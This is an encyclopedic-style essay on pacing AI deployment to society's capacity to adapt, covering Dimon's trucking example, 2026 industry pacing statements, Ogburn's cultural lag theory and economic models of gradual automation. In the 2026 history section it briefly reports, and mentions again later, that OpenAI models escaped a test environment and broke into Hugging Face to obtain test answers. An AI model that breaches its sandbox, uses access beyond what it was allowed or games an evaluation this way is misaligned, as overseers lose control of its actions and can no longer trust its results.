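# Pacing AI deployment to society's measured capacity to adapt

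## What it means to pace AI to society's capacity to adapt

Pacing AI deployment to society's capacity to adapt means introducing artificial intelligence into workplaces, schools and public services only as fast as the people and institutions there can adjust to it. Its proponents want to use measurements of that capacity to decide when the next stage of a rollout may begin. Adaptive capacity is the ability of a society or institution to adjust to lasting change over months and years. It differs from coping capacity, which is the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it immediately afterward. After a factory closes, for example, a town may cope through the first winter on savings and unemployment benefits but fail to adapt, leaving its former factory workers still without work five years later.

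Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, argued for something like this at Davos in January 2026, using trucking as his example (World Economic Forum, 2026). The United States has 2 million commercial trucks, and AI may come to drive them all. Dimon thought the switch made obvious sense because it would save lives, speed up deliveries and cut carbon emissions. But he expected civil unrest if 2 million people went at once from a job paying $150,000 a year to one that might pay $25,000, so he argued that the trucks should be phased in. His interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, asked whether he really wanted the government to tell JPMorgan that it could not lay off large numbers of people. According to Banking Dive, he said the bank would agree "if we have to do that to save society".

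The argument depends on how fast the trucks displace drivers (displacement being the loss of jobs or tasks to a new technology, before those affected find other work) and how fast the drivers find other work. It doesn't depend on the wages, which are Dimon's own round figures. If, for illustration, 200,000 former drivers a year can find decent work and the fleets switch overnight, the last driver waits ten years for a job. If the fleets instead switch at 200,000 trucks a year, hardly any driver waits, but some of the safety gain on the roads arrives a decade late. The adjustment takes ten years either way, and phasing in moves the wait from the drivers to everybody who stood to gain from the trucks. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of waiting does, and Dimon judged that a sudden mass of ruined drivers would be worse.

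"Phase it in" is still only advice, and no regulator could act on it as it stands. A pacing rule is a rule that speeds up, slows or holds a rollout according to a measurement of adaptive capacity or of strain on it. To turn Dimon's advice into one takes five parts:

1. A quantity to measure. For the truckers it might be the share of displaced drivers who, within a year, have found work at something near their old wage.
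2. Someone to measure it, with access to the data and preferably no stake in the answer: a statistics office, say, or an independent institute.
3. A trigger, the value of the measurement at which the rollout must stop or may resume. Sixty per cent of drivers back in comparable work would be one.
4. A gate, a point beyond which the rollout may not go until a stated condition holds, such as the issue of licences for the next 200,000 driverless trucks.
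5. An authority that can close the gate and reopen it, over the protests of the fleet owners when it closes and of the drivers when it opens.

Nobody has to act on the measurement unless a trigger requires it, and a gate that nobody has the power to reopen is a ban. Dimon roughly described a gate and an authority but left out the rest. He said government and business should step in if AI "goes too fast for society", according to Computer Weekly. Somebody would have to measure whether it does, but he didn't say how or who, and the only trigger he named was the unrest itself.

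Dimon would have the government limit layoffs but not AI itself. "You're not going to slow it down," he said of AI (Fore, 2026, *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people*). In practice, limiting layoffs is hard to separate from slowing the technology, because a fleet owner who must keep paying drivers saves much less by buying driverless trucks and will probably buy fewer of them. Dimon wanted retraining, relocation and income support alongside the limit. He conceded that Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers who lose jobs or wages to offshoring, had been "incredibly poorly done".

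### Pauses, safety tests and limits on development

A pause stops an activity outright, for a fixed term or until further notice, whatever the state of the labour market. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. A pacing rule can also make a company wait, but a measurement of society's capacity to adapt determines when the wait ends. A good enough result can oblige the authority to let a rollout go faster than planned.

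People also confuse pacing with safety testing, which examines the model itself. A driverless truck could pass every safety test and still put 2 million drivers out of work, and the better it drives, the sooner it would do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists testing and auditing among five principles for legislation and would let the government block releases that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. That scheme has a gate and an authority, but its tests would measure the model and its safeguards, while a pacing rule in the sense used here measures society's capacity to adapt. The two overlap when a model's danger depends on how prepared people are for it, as with a model that finds software flaws faster than anyone can repair them.

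The confusion that matters most for the events of 2026 is between development and deployment. Development means making models more capable, and deployment means releasing them and putting them to use. To limit the speed of development, Amodei's November principles include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company may not use a markedly more capable new model to improve its successors. The waiting period itself would not stop the company from selling that model to every school and haulage firm in the country on the first day. A gate on deployment, by contrast, leaves the company free to keep developing more capable models.

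The two affect each other, because nobody can deploy a model that hasn't been built. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of that length, applied from January 2027 to every incremental improvement, would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that capping the share of computing power companies spend on making models more capable would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year. These are medians or rough estimates from the forecasters' own modelling, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. Even if the estimates are right, a limit on development gives everyone the same extra time, although truckers might need ten years to adapt and a hospital's billing office six months.

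### How pacing became a live proposal

Almost everything called pacing in 2026 concerned development. The push came from inside the AI companies, after a series of alarming disclosures, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists by date. On 4 June Anthropic reported that its model Claude now wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code, and called for a mechanism for the world to pause together. The company's reason was partly social, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes its wish for "more time to deal with its immense implications". On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test they were taking. Limits on deployment would have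 done little to prevent this, because the models were in an internal evaluation and OpenAI had never meant to release one of them.

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full, with 1,224 signatures, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It makes one request, that the US government support international work on the technology and institutions with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted these in place first and did not ask anyone to slow down yet, arguing that no company or country is in a position to do so alone. They gave broader reasons for the request, writing that companies, governments and the wider public might need "the option to buy time" so that they could deal with new risks, improve security and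 supervise AI more closely. They did not propose a way to measure how much time society needs, or say what should trigger a slowdown.

The signatories made up about 4 per cent of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operations, according to a tally that thezvi reproduces, though they included several chief scientists and Amodei. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, but in different terms. OpenAI wrote that AI progress may at some point become so fast that the world will need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work on the tools under American leadership. Anthropic supported the statement outright and wanted such tools "so society can prepare". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to Anthropic's wording when he spoke for himself in a podcast quoted by Axios, saying it might be necessary to pace development to allow "enough time for society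 to harden around some of these new capability levels".

The US government, meanwhile, was already holding back deployment. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described two months in which the Trump administration restricted some frontier systems and let others through, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another and split it into restricted tiers. So by the summer of 2026 the United States had ways to restrict deployment and an authority willing to use them, but no published criteria for when to do so.

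In a letter in early September (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on AI safety called on the companies to set up a pacing framework immediately by mutual agreement. They wrote that the companies should work together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. This is at least the outline of a trigger, but it again depends on the state of safety research and does not take into account the readiness of schools or labour markets.

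Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for three things:

- Every frontier company should give outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
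- Democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that the companies spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. In the essay, he also named serious economic disruption among the risks and argued that society must have a say in how people use the technology and needs time for public deliberation. But none of his three steps would measure disruption or hold back a product because of it. The evaluators would work inside the AI companies, where they could learn a great deal about training runs but very little about how AI affects workers such as truckers.

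Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei the same day, Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Amodei was proposing to slow a race he was winning while preparing to take his company public. The objection to self-policing is slightly unfair to Amodei's text, which asks for government involvement. It applies better to the accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the accord as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's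 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

### The main positions

Some would pace deployment itself, as Dimon proposed in January. They think that adopting a technology faster than society can adjust causes unemployment and unrest, and that avoiding this harm justifies the delay. Others would help more drivers find new work instead of reducing the number who lose their jobs. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about how fast and how large the job losses will be is no excuse for failing to help workers today. These views are compatible, and Dimon held both.

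A larger camp would leave the speed to the market because they think firms adopt new technology slowly anyway and the damage has yet to appear. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reported that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Rogers (2026), in *Here's why I'm still not panicking about AI, 88,000 layoffs later*, blamed the slump in jobs on hype. By then Dimon had moved some way towards this camp. Revell (2026), in *Dimon urges calm over fear about AI's impact on jobs*, reported that he told people to stop being "breathless" about job losses, arguing that technology has always created new work. However, a calm labour market is weaker evidence against a pacing rule than it looks, because such a rule would let deployment continue under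 those conditions.

Other people doubt that anyone could run such a rule, even if it were desirable. Some of them signed the July statement. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. He was talking about pacing development. The objection to pacing deployment is that no measurement of a society's capacity is good enough to base a decision on.

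The remaining objection is that delay does harm. If driverless trucks save lives, phasing them in over several years means that some people die who would otherwise have lived. Amodei, in the essay that calls for slowing down, recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. A lot of money is also at stake. Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to AI, and describes a fear among US companies and policymakers that China would take the lead if the US slowed down alone.

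## Cultural lag theory and how far it describes AI

Proposals to pace AI assume that laws, schools and labour markets adjust to a technology more slowly than it spreads. The American sociologist William Ogburn (1886–1959) turned that assumption into a theory in *Social Change* (1922). He used the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in technology and the adjustment of laws, customs and institutions to it. He also tried to measure such a delay, and ran into difficulties that anyone basing a pacing rule on measurements of adjustment will also face.

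### Material and adaptive culture

Ogburn divided culture into material and non-material culture. Material culture is the things people make and use, such as houses, factories, machines and raw materials. Non-material culture is everything else that people hand down, from religion to tax law. He called the part of non-material culture that helps people live with material things "adaptive culture". The rules for running a machine belong entirely to adaptive culture, but the family belongs to it only partly. Brinkman and Brinkman point out in *Cultural Lag* that families had to rearrange themselves when the factory system took work out of the home, but some of their functions, such as having children, stayed the same.

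According to the hypothesis, these parts of culture depend on each other but change at different speeds. When a new industry arrives, the old rules stay in force for years or decades, even though the conditions they suited are gone. Ogburn called this maladjustment. In one of his examples, early American settlers had more trees than they could use and needed farmland, so it made sense to clear the forest as fast as possible. Ogburn judged that population and industry had grown enough by about 1875 to make conservation necessary, but no serious conservation movement existed until about 1904. He put the lag at a quarter of a century or more.

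Godin's *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), a study of Ogburn's work on invention, lists Ogburn's explanations for why the rules change so slowly, including vested interests, tradition, habit and the convenience of existing ways. *Social Change* adds a less obvious explanation, that an institution usually has to fit several things at once, and if only one of them changes, the others keep the institution from changing. In Ogburn's example, factory work was changing the position of women, but family life was keeping it as it was. Schools face a similar problem with AI. A school could rewrite its homework policy in a term, but its exams must satisfy universities and employers, who may not have changed anything.

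Ogburn expected the lags to accumulate. Inventions are mostly new combinations of older ones, so the number of possible inventions grows faster than the stock they come from, as the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* explains. For example, doubling the number of existing elements from 10 to 20 increases the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. Ogburn doubted that religion or the family accumulates in the same way. If he was right, machines would keep changing faster while institutions would not. He thought the backlog might eventually grow so large that people would clear it all at once, in what would probably be called a revolution.

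### Industrial accidents and the law

Ogburn tested the hypothesis in detail on one case, the law on who pays when a worker is hurt. Under the old common law of negligence, an injured person sued whoever was at fault. A man gored by a vicious bull that had got loose, for example, could sue its owner. Ogburn thought this was reasonable for a society of farms and hand tools, where accidents were few and master and servant knew each other.

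Courts then gave employers three defences, starting in England in 1837 and in the United States in 1841. An employer owed nothing if the worker had accepted the job's ordinary risks by taking it, if the worker's own carelessness had contributed to the accident, or if a fellow worker had caused it. Meanwhile, dangerous workplaces multiplied. American railways grew from about 2,800 miles in 1840 to 53,000 in 1870 and 250,000 in 1910.

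Nobody had counted the early accidents, so Ogburn estimated them. From figures for 1913, he calculated about one accidental death a year for every thousand men in industrial jobs. He applied that rate to the 3.5 million men who held such jobs in 1870, which gave 3,500 deaths for that year. Figures for 1917 showed about 30 disabilities of four weeks or longer, and about 100 shorter ones, for every death. At those ratios, there were roughly 100,000 longer disabilities and 350,000 shorter ones in 1870. The same method gives 300,000 deaths over the forty years to 1910. Ogburn was assuming that work was as dangerous in 1870 as in 1913. He knew that this was a guess, but argued that even half as many accidents would have been a large number.

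The eventual solution was workers' compensation, under which employers pay according to the injury and nobody has to prove fault. Germany and Austria passed such laws in the 1880s, and Britain, France and Italy in the 1890s. Most American states kept the old law or repaired parts of it. Alabama weakened the fellow-worker defence in 1885, and by 1907 six more states had copied the change. Injured workers there still got very little. In a New York study of 902 workers with temporary disabilities, 397 received nothing from their employers, and another 304 received less than half of what the injury had cost them. When workers won in court, legal costs took 10 to 50 per cent of the award.

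Maryland passed a limited workers' compensation law in 1902, Montana passed another in 1909, and New York passed a general one in 1910, but the courts struck down all three. Five states had compensation laws in force at the beginning of 1912, 22 had them by 1915, and all but six of the 48 had them by January 1922. Ogburn dated the adjustment to about 1915 and the need for it to somewhere between 1850 and 1870, a lag of about half a century. The laws also made accidents expensive for employers. In a group of iron and steel plants, the accident rate fell by about half in the five years after 1912, though Ogburn did not attribute the whole decline to the laws.

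Three legislatures acted and judges undid their work, so the case is more complicated than slow law falling behind fast technology. If the railways had grown more slowly, fewer people would have been hurt in the meantime. But extra time helps the law adapt only if somebody is able to use it, and it is hard to see how it would have changed the judges' reading of the constitution.

### Four steps for measuring a lag

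Ogburn had to defend the theory all his life. In *Cultural Lag as Theory*, a paper of 1957, he gave a definition that Godin quotes. A lag occurs when one of two correlated parts of culture changes before the other, or changes more, "thereby causing less adjustment between the two parts than existed previously". To demonstrate a lag in this sense takes four steps, and Ogburn had followed all of them in the accident case:

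1. Identify two things that depend on each other. He chose the number of industrial accidents and the law on who pays for them.
2. Show that they once fitted together. Accidents were few in the age of hand tools, and a lawsuit against the guilty party dealt with them tolerably well.
3. Establish by dates that one changed before the other, or changed more. Industry had made accidents common by 1870 at the latest, and compensation laws spread around 1915.
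4. Show that the fit became worse in between. Most injured workers recovered little or nothing.

The third step of this procedure measures the length of the lag in years, and the fourth measures the degree of maladjustment at a particular time, such as the share of injured workers who went without compensation.

Only the second number is of much use to a pacing rule, because nobody can know the length of a lag until it has ended. An official in 1890 could only have guessed when the states would act, and therefore how far behind the law was. But the same official could have surveyed 900 injured workers that year and again the next to learn whether conditions were getting better or worse. A statistics office could track truck drivers' re-employment in the same way during a rollout of driverless trucks.

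### Which criticisms survive

Godin's list of the theory's critics runs from Woodard in 1934 to Carr and Stermer in 1952 and includes Mueller and Schneider. According to *Sociology and Scientism*, Ogburn's fellow sociologists in the 1930s, usually those to his left, doubted that the idea was useful or neutral, while humanists saw him as an uncritical apologist for technology.

The theory's neutrality is doubtful because calling accident law "badly adjusted" in 1880 implies that it ought to have been different. Ogburn thought it unjust that workers should bear the whole cost of injuries caused by the machines. Most people would now agree, but a factory owner of 1880, protected by the three defences, might have thought the law well adjusted. C. Wright Mills argued in *The Sociological Imagination* (1959) that theorists of cultural lag pass off their judgements about what ought to have changed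 as statements about the order of events. Mueller (1938) had raised a related problem with the claim that the family lagged behind industry. Rural and urban families experienced industrialisation differently, as did housewives and working husbands, so it is unclear whose adjustment the claim is about. Alter (1988), in *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, thinks this mixture of fact and judgement kept the theory popular because it let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing impartial.

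This criticism still holds. Ogburn conceded some of it in 1922, when he wrote that adjustment is relative and rarely perfect, but that does not settle who decides how much adjustment is enough. A researcher can, however, state the standard openly. The factory owner could have checked whether fewer than one injured worker in four recovered half of their losses, whatever he thought of the result. Somebody would still have had to decide that one in four was too few, because survey data could not settle that question. Setting each trigger in a pacing rule requires the same kind of decision.

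Other critics argued that cultural lag could not be measured. Mueller objected that sociologists applied the word "lag" to things with no common scale and to gaps in time nobody could measure. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist* (2023), concludes that the hypothesis cannot be measured, falsified or replicated. Ogburn himself had acknowledged much of this difficulty. By Godin's account, he wrote in 1922 that adaptation is a matter of degree, that changes are sometimes very gradual, and that adaptive culture is hard to define.

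The length of the lag in accident law depends heavily on the starting date. It is 65 years counting from 1850, 45 from 1870, and about 30 from the mid-1880s, by which time Germany had shown that a compensation law was possible. The end is much easier to date because 37 states acted within ten years. Even with exact dates, though, lags in different fields would not be comparable. Ogburn found a lag of about 50 years in accident law and about 25 in forestry, but the longer lag did not necessarily do twice as much harm. An average lag for a whole society would therefore mean very little, and a rule for AI would need separate measurements for haulage and for schools.

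Osborne's verdict still seems too harsh for a single, well-documented case, though it is fairer for the general hypothesis. If the New York study had found that most of the 902 workers were properly paid, Ogburn's claim of maladjustment would have been seriously weakened. Osborne also finds selective bias in the general hypothesis, which could easily arise because people remember the laws that came fifty years late and have little reason to write about those that came on time.

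A further objection is that technology doesn't always change first. Briggle and Mitcham, in their encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag*, note that scholars such as Max Weber and Lynn White believed that cultural change preceded modern technology in Europe. Ogburn agreed that this could happen, and gave the example of India in the early years of Buddhism, where religion changed first and other parts of culture followed. In his 1957 reply, quoted by Brinkman and Brinkman, he wrote that the leading variable "may be technological, economic, ideological, or anything else". He claimed only that in modern times most changes begin with material things.

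That answers the objection, but if anything can lead and anything can lag, a sociologist can always find some pair of institutions that fits the theory. Brinkman and Brinkman, in an earlier paper, quote the complaint that a theory with "lags" in it "can be reconciled with virtually any configuration". Advocates of pacing can avoid this problem because they need only show that AI is spreading faster than people can adjust in the particular places where they want a rule, which doesn't require a general law of history.

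Mills also noted that entrenched interests can hold a technology back, for example through their control of patents, and that in such cases the technology is the part that lags. The people who own a technology therefore partly decide its pace. AI companies already decide when to release a model and to whom, so it makes little sense to treat their pace as fixed and expect everyone else to adjust to it.

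Ogburn also distinguished an invention's immediate effects on its makers and users from its later effects on institutions, which he thought were larger and much harder to trace. Many inventions act on the same institution at once. In his illustration, four influences converge on one change, so each accounts for a quarter of it. Six more join at the next stage, which reduces the original invention's share to a tenth. Similarly, a town's unemployment in 2026 may reflect AI, interest rates, tariffs and a closed mine. A rule that stopped the rollout of AI whenever unemployment rose would often stop it because of something other than AI.

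### From cultural lag to the "pacing problem"

Ogburn's remedy came close to pacing. He directed the research for President Hoover's committee on social trends, which in 1933 recommended slowing changes that came too fast as well as speeding up those that lagged, as Godin reports. Ogburn put more effort into speeding up the changes that lagged. He wanted societies to produce "social inventions" to match the mechanical ones, and he and his colleague S. C. Gilfillan listed fifty, including patent laws, passports, IQ tests and basketball.

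Ogburn also believed there was time to prepare. He and Gilfillan estimated that the median invention took 33 years to go from its origin to being ready for the market, and a 1937 government report from a committee Ogburn chaired treated such delays as an opportunity to plan. The warning is much shorter for AI. A company can release a new model to the public on the day it finishes testing it, so society has to do most of its adjusting after release.

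Alvin Toffler took the idea further in *Future Shock* (1970). He worried about individuals as well as institutions, and thought too much change in too short a time would leave people disoriented. Briggle and Mitcham quote his call for "social change-regulators" and for strategies that would speed up some changes and slow down others. In line with the criticism of "adjustment", they caution that the slower part of a culture need not be the part that ought to change, so choosing what to slow down involves deciding what kind of society people want.

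Lawyers now call a version of cultural lag the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, co-edited a 2011 book on it with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*. Ogburn thought that institutions were slow, but Marchant thinks that legislatures, regulators and courts are becoming slower because of political deadlock and ever more demanding procedures, so the gap would grow even if technology kept a steady speed.

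Others think the problem is overstated. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, argued in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that the idea of law falling behind technology combines several different problems. A new activity may need its own rule, or an existing rule may be unclear in how it applies, cover too much or too little, or no longer serve its purpose. Often a new technology creates no legal problem at all. Using a chatbot to cheat pensioners out of their savings, for example, is already fraud, so it requires no new law. A driverless truck is a harder case, because a traffic code may assume that every vehicle has a driver who can be fined. Her distinctions suggest using pacing only in fields where the law has a gap, and only until someone fills it.

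### Does society already pace AI?

Institutions that are slow to change may also be slow to adopt AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which can transform an economy but take decades to do so. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, adoption (a person or firm deciding to use a product) and diffusion (the wider spread of use). They see speed limits at every stage, and argue that diffusion can go no faster than people, organisations and institutions change. If that is true, society is already pacing AI, and a pacing rule would add bureaucracy to something that happens without it.

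Much of the argument does not depend on how quickly the models have improved since the essay appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor expect benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment, and they say AI's effects would still be slow even if progress in AI methods sped up without limit. To refute them, someone would have to show that organisations are changing faster than they used to.

Their evidence from high-stakes fields is good. They had compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individual people will do or what will happen to them, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most of the systems used simple statistical methods that were decades old. A hospital tool from the software company Epic shows why buyers are cautious. It was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and did well in the company's own tests, but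 in use it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the sepsis.

Regulators slow deployment further. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Narayanan and Kapoor find it credible that existing rules for high-risk AI are too onerous, the opposite of what we would expect if law lagged behind technology.

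Outside these fields they rely on history, above all on electricity. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. The large gains came nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, when owners rebuilt their factories around the production line, reorganised the work and trained people differently. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so an AI system has to learn it separately inside each firm. The same reasoning suggests that the 2 million trucks in Jamie Dimon's example would not switch to automation overnight. The essay quotes the researcher Karen Levy, who points out that truck drivers also inspect their vehicles, secure the freight, make repairs and handle paperwork. She expects automation to reach those tasks much later than highway driving.

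The essay's adoption figures are from August 2024, when 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, less than two years after the first mass-market product was released. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent of adults after three years. But most people used AI so little that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all working hours, or between 12 minutes and an hour and 24 minutes of the average worker's 40-hour week. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a personal computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, and that by some measures generative AI may have spread more slowly than the computer did.

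The choice between these figures would greatly affect how a pacing rule worked. A rule that held back new releases once its measure of AI use reached a fifth would have taken effect before August 2024 if it measured the share of adults who had used AI, but would not have come close to taking effect if it measured the share of working hours that involved AI.

By the end of 2026 those figures are more than two years old, and adoption in some places has gone much further. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's internal code, but Anthropic is an especially easy case. Its engineers helped build the tool, a computer can check much of what it produces, and nobody needs a licence to use it. A hospital has none of these advantages. Anthropic's experience is evidence of how fast AI can spread where the usual obstacles are missing, but not of how much those obstacles have shrunk elsewhere. Peter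 McCrory found that AI had no significant effect on American jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted this, but we would also expect it if AI had spread quickly and mostly helped people do their existing work.

Slow diffusion also does not guarantee adequate adjustment, and Ogburn's case is evidence against the essay's optimism. Between 1870 and 1910, American railway mileage grew almost fivefold and the number of men in industrial jobs rose from 3.5 million to more than 15 million. This was the kind of decades-long diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, yet accident law still failed to keep up. Railway companies could expand as fast as they could lay track and train crews. They did not have to wait until injured workers had a reliable way to get compensation, because the workers bore most of the losses from accidents.

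The natural limit on the speed of adoption is therefore the adopter's own capacity to adapt. A haulage firm will buy driverless trucks when it has worked out how to run them, and it has no commercial reason to wait for its former drivers to find other jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the general point when they discuss safety. They write that American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed at the expense of safety until regulation made them bear the costs of accidents, which other people had been paying. They expect industry-specific rules to do the same for AI. Displacement could be treated as another such cost. A tax or a duty to retrain displaced workers might then work as well as a pacing rule, but slow adoption alone would not protect the drivers.

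Slow adoption does not limit misuse. Ogburn thought that the social effect of an invention depends on how many people use it. In a passage Godin quotes, he says that one car on a city street changes nothing, while tens of thousands at a crossroads cause injuries and a demand for traffic rules. This is true of cars and probably of most office software, but a single criminal with a capable model can do a lot of damage before institutions such as hospitals have even begun to discuss AI. A model can also cause harm before its release, as the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal test showed. Slow adoption may even make misuse worse if attackers take up new tools sooner than defenders do. For catastrophic risks in general, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments build resilience in advance, however slowly AI spreads through the rest of the economy.

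## Economic models of how fast a technology should spread

If driverless trucks are going to replace 2 million drivers sooner or later, it is not obvious that replacing them slowly does the drivers any good. Suppose that firms lay off N workers at an even pace over T years, and that people who are out of work find jobs at a constant rate r per year. When the rollout ends, the number out of work is

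(N/T)/r × (1 − e^(−rT))

Here (N/T)/r is the level of unemployment at which as many people find work each year as lose it, and the term in brackets is the fraction of that level reached by the end of the rollout. With 2 million drivers and r = 0.5, meaning a driver is out of work for two years on average, a one-year rollout ends with about 1.57 million people out of work and a ten-year rollout with about 0.40 million.

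The total time out of work, however, is 4 million person-years in both cases, because each driver still needs two years on average to find a job. The slower rollout also means that the average truck switches after five years instead of six months, so society gives up 9 million truck-years of whatever a driverless truck saves in lives, fuel and delivery time.

Slowing down therefore helps only if something in this arithmetic is wrong or can change. Jobs may be harder to find when many people look at once. If the job market can absorb only 200,000 drivers a year, as in the earlier example, an overnight switch causes 10 million person-years of waiting and a ten-year rollout causes almost none. Hardship may also rise faster than the number out of work, for instance because businesses across whole towns lose their customers. If it rose with the square of that number, the one-year rollout would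 cause about 2.7 times as much hardship as the ten-year one. Or somebody may use the extra time to raise r, perhaps through retraining. Doubling r to 1 would cut the total from 4 million person-years to 2 million.

### Workers stuck in declining jobs

Many people whose work a machine can do keep their jobs for years at falling wages. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) model an economy of groups of jobs, which they call islands. On some islands, a new technology can do the same work at an ever lower cost, and wages fall to match that cost. Workers leave for other islands at a fixed rate. Everybody gains in the long run, so the harm occurs only during the transition.

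The model's estimate of how fast workers leave affected jobs comes from American wage records. People who held routine jobs in 1985, such as clerks and production workers, had 16 per cent less wage growth by 2007 than comparable workers. The model reproduces that loss when only 2.7 per cent of workers leave the affected jobs each year. Generational turnover adds another 2 per cent a year, so half of the affected households are still in those jobs after nearly 15 years. They would not show up in the unemployment rate, because they have work.

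Since the harm is temporary, the best remedy in the model is a temporary tax on the machines. For a single group of affected workers, the formula for the tax rate comes down to three things multiplied together:

(wages in the affected jobs ÷ spending on the technology) × (extra value of a dollar to those workers) × (percentage fall in their wages when use of the technology rises by 1 per cent)

The full formula adds up such terms for every group. The "extra value" is how much more a dollar is worth to these workers than to the average person, because they have had to cut their spending. Suppose the affected jobs pay $100 billion in wages, firms spend $100 billion on the machines, a dollar is worth 20 per cent more to the workers, and their wages fall by 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in machines. The tax is then 1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. It falls to 1.5 per cent once half of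 those wages have gone and spending on machines has doubled, and to zero when nobody is left in the affected jobs.

Lehr and Restrepo apply the formula to routine jobs, Chinese competition with American factories, and Colombia's 1990 trade reform. Gains and losses are percentages of consumption, and the ranges depend mainly on how well workers can borrow and share risks.

| | Routine jobs, US, from 1985 | Chinese imports, US, from 1991 | Tariff cuts, Colombia, from 1990 |
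|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers affected | about 28% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Rate of leaving the affected jobs, per year | 2.7% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Affected workers' loss without the policy | 1–3% | 10–12% | 10–12% |
| Everyone else's gain without the policy | 8% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Best tax or extra tariff early on | 7–16% | 6–15% | 6–14% |
| Policy's benefit to affected workers | 2–4 points | 1–3 points | 1–2 points |
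| Policy's cost to everyone else | 1–2 points | 0.01–0.05 points | 0.1–0.2 points |

For routine jobs, the majority gives up roughly as much in total as the affected minority gains, so the case for the tax rests on a dollar being worth more to people whose wages are falling. Where workers can save, the best policy keeps the machines out almost completely for about five years and then phases them in, which is very close to a gate with an announced opening date. The delay gives people time to build up savings and move.

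Colombia cut its effective tariffs from about 75 per cent to about 25 per cent by 1992. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that such a fast reform would have been right only if workers left the exposed industries at 20 per cent a year. But their model omits one reason for the speed. The government had planned a gradual reform, but feared that firms would not believe in it and that later politicians might stop it halfway.

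Lehr and Restrepo also found that slower technological progress would have made people worse off, which counts against slowing AI itself. With no taxes, halving the speed of progress would have caused a loss equivalent to 0.42 per cent of consumption for automation and 0.05 per cent for Chinese imports. With the best taxes in place, faster progress is always better. A small tax and slower progress both protect wages, but the tax wastes very little output and raises money that the government can hand back, while slower progress keeps the real cost of the machines higher for longer and raises no money.

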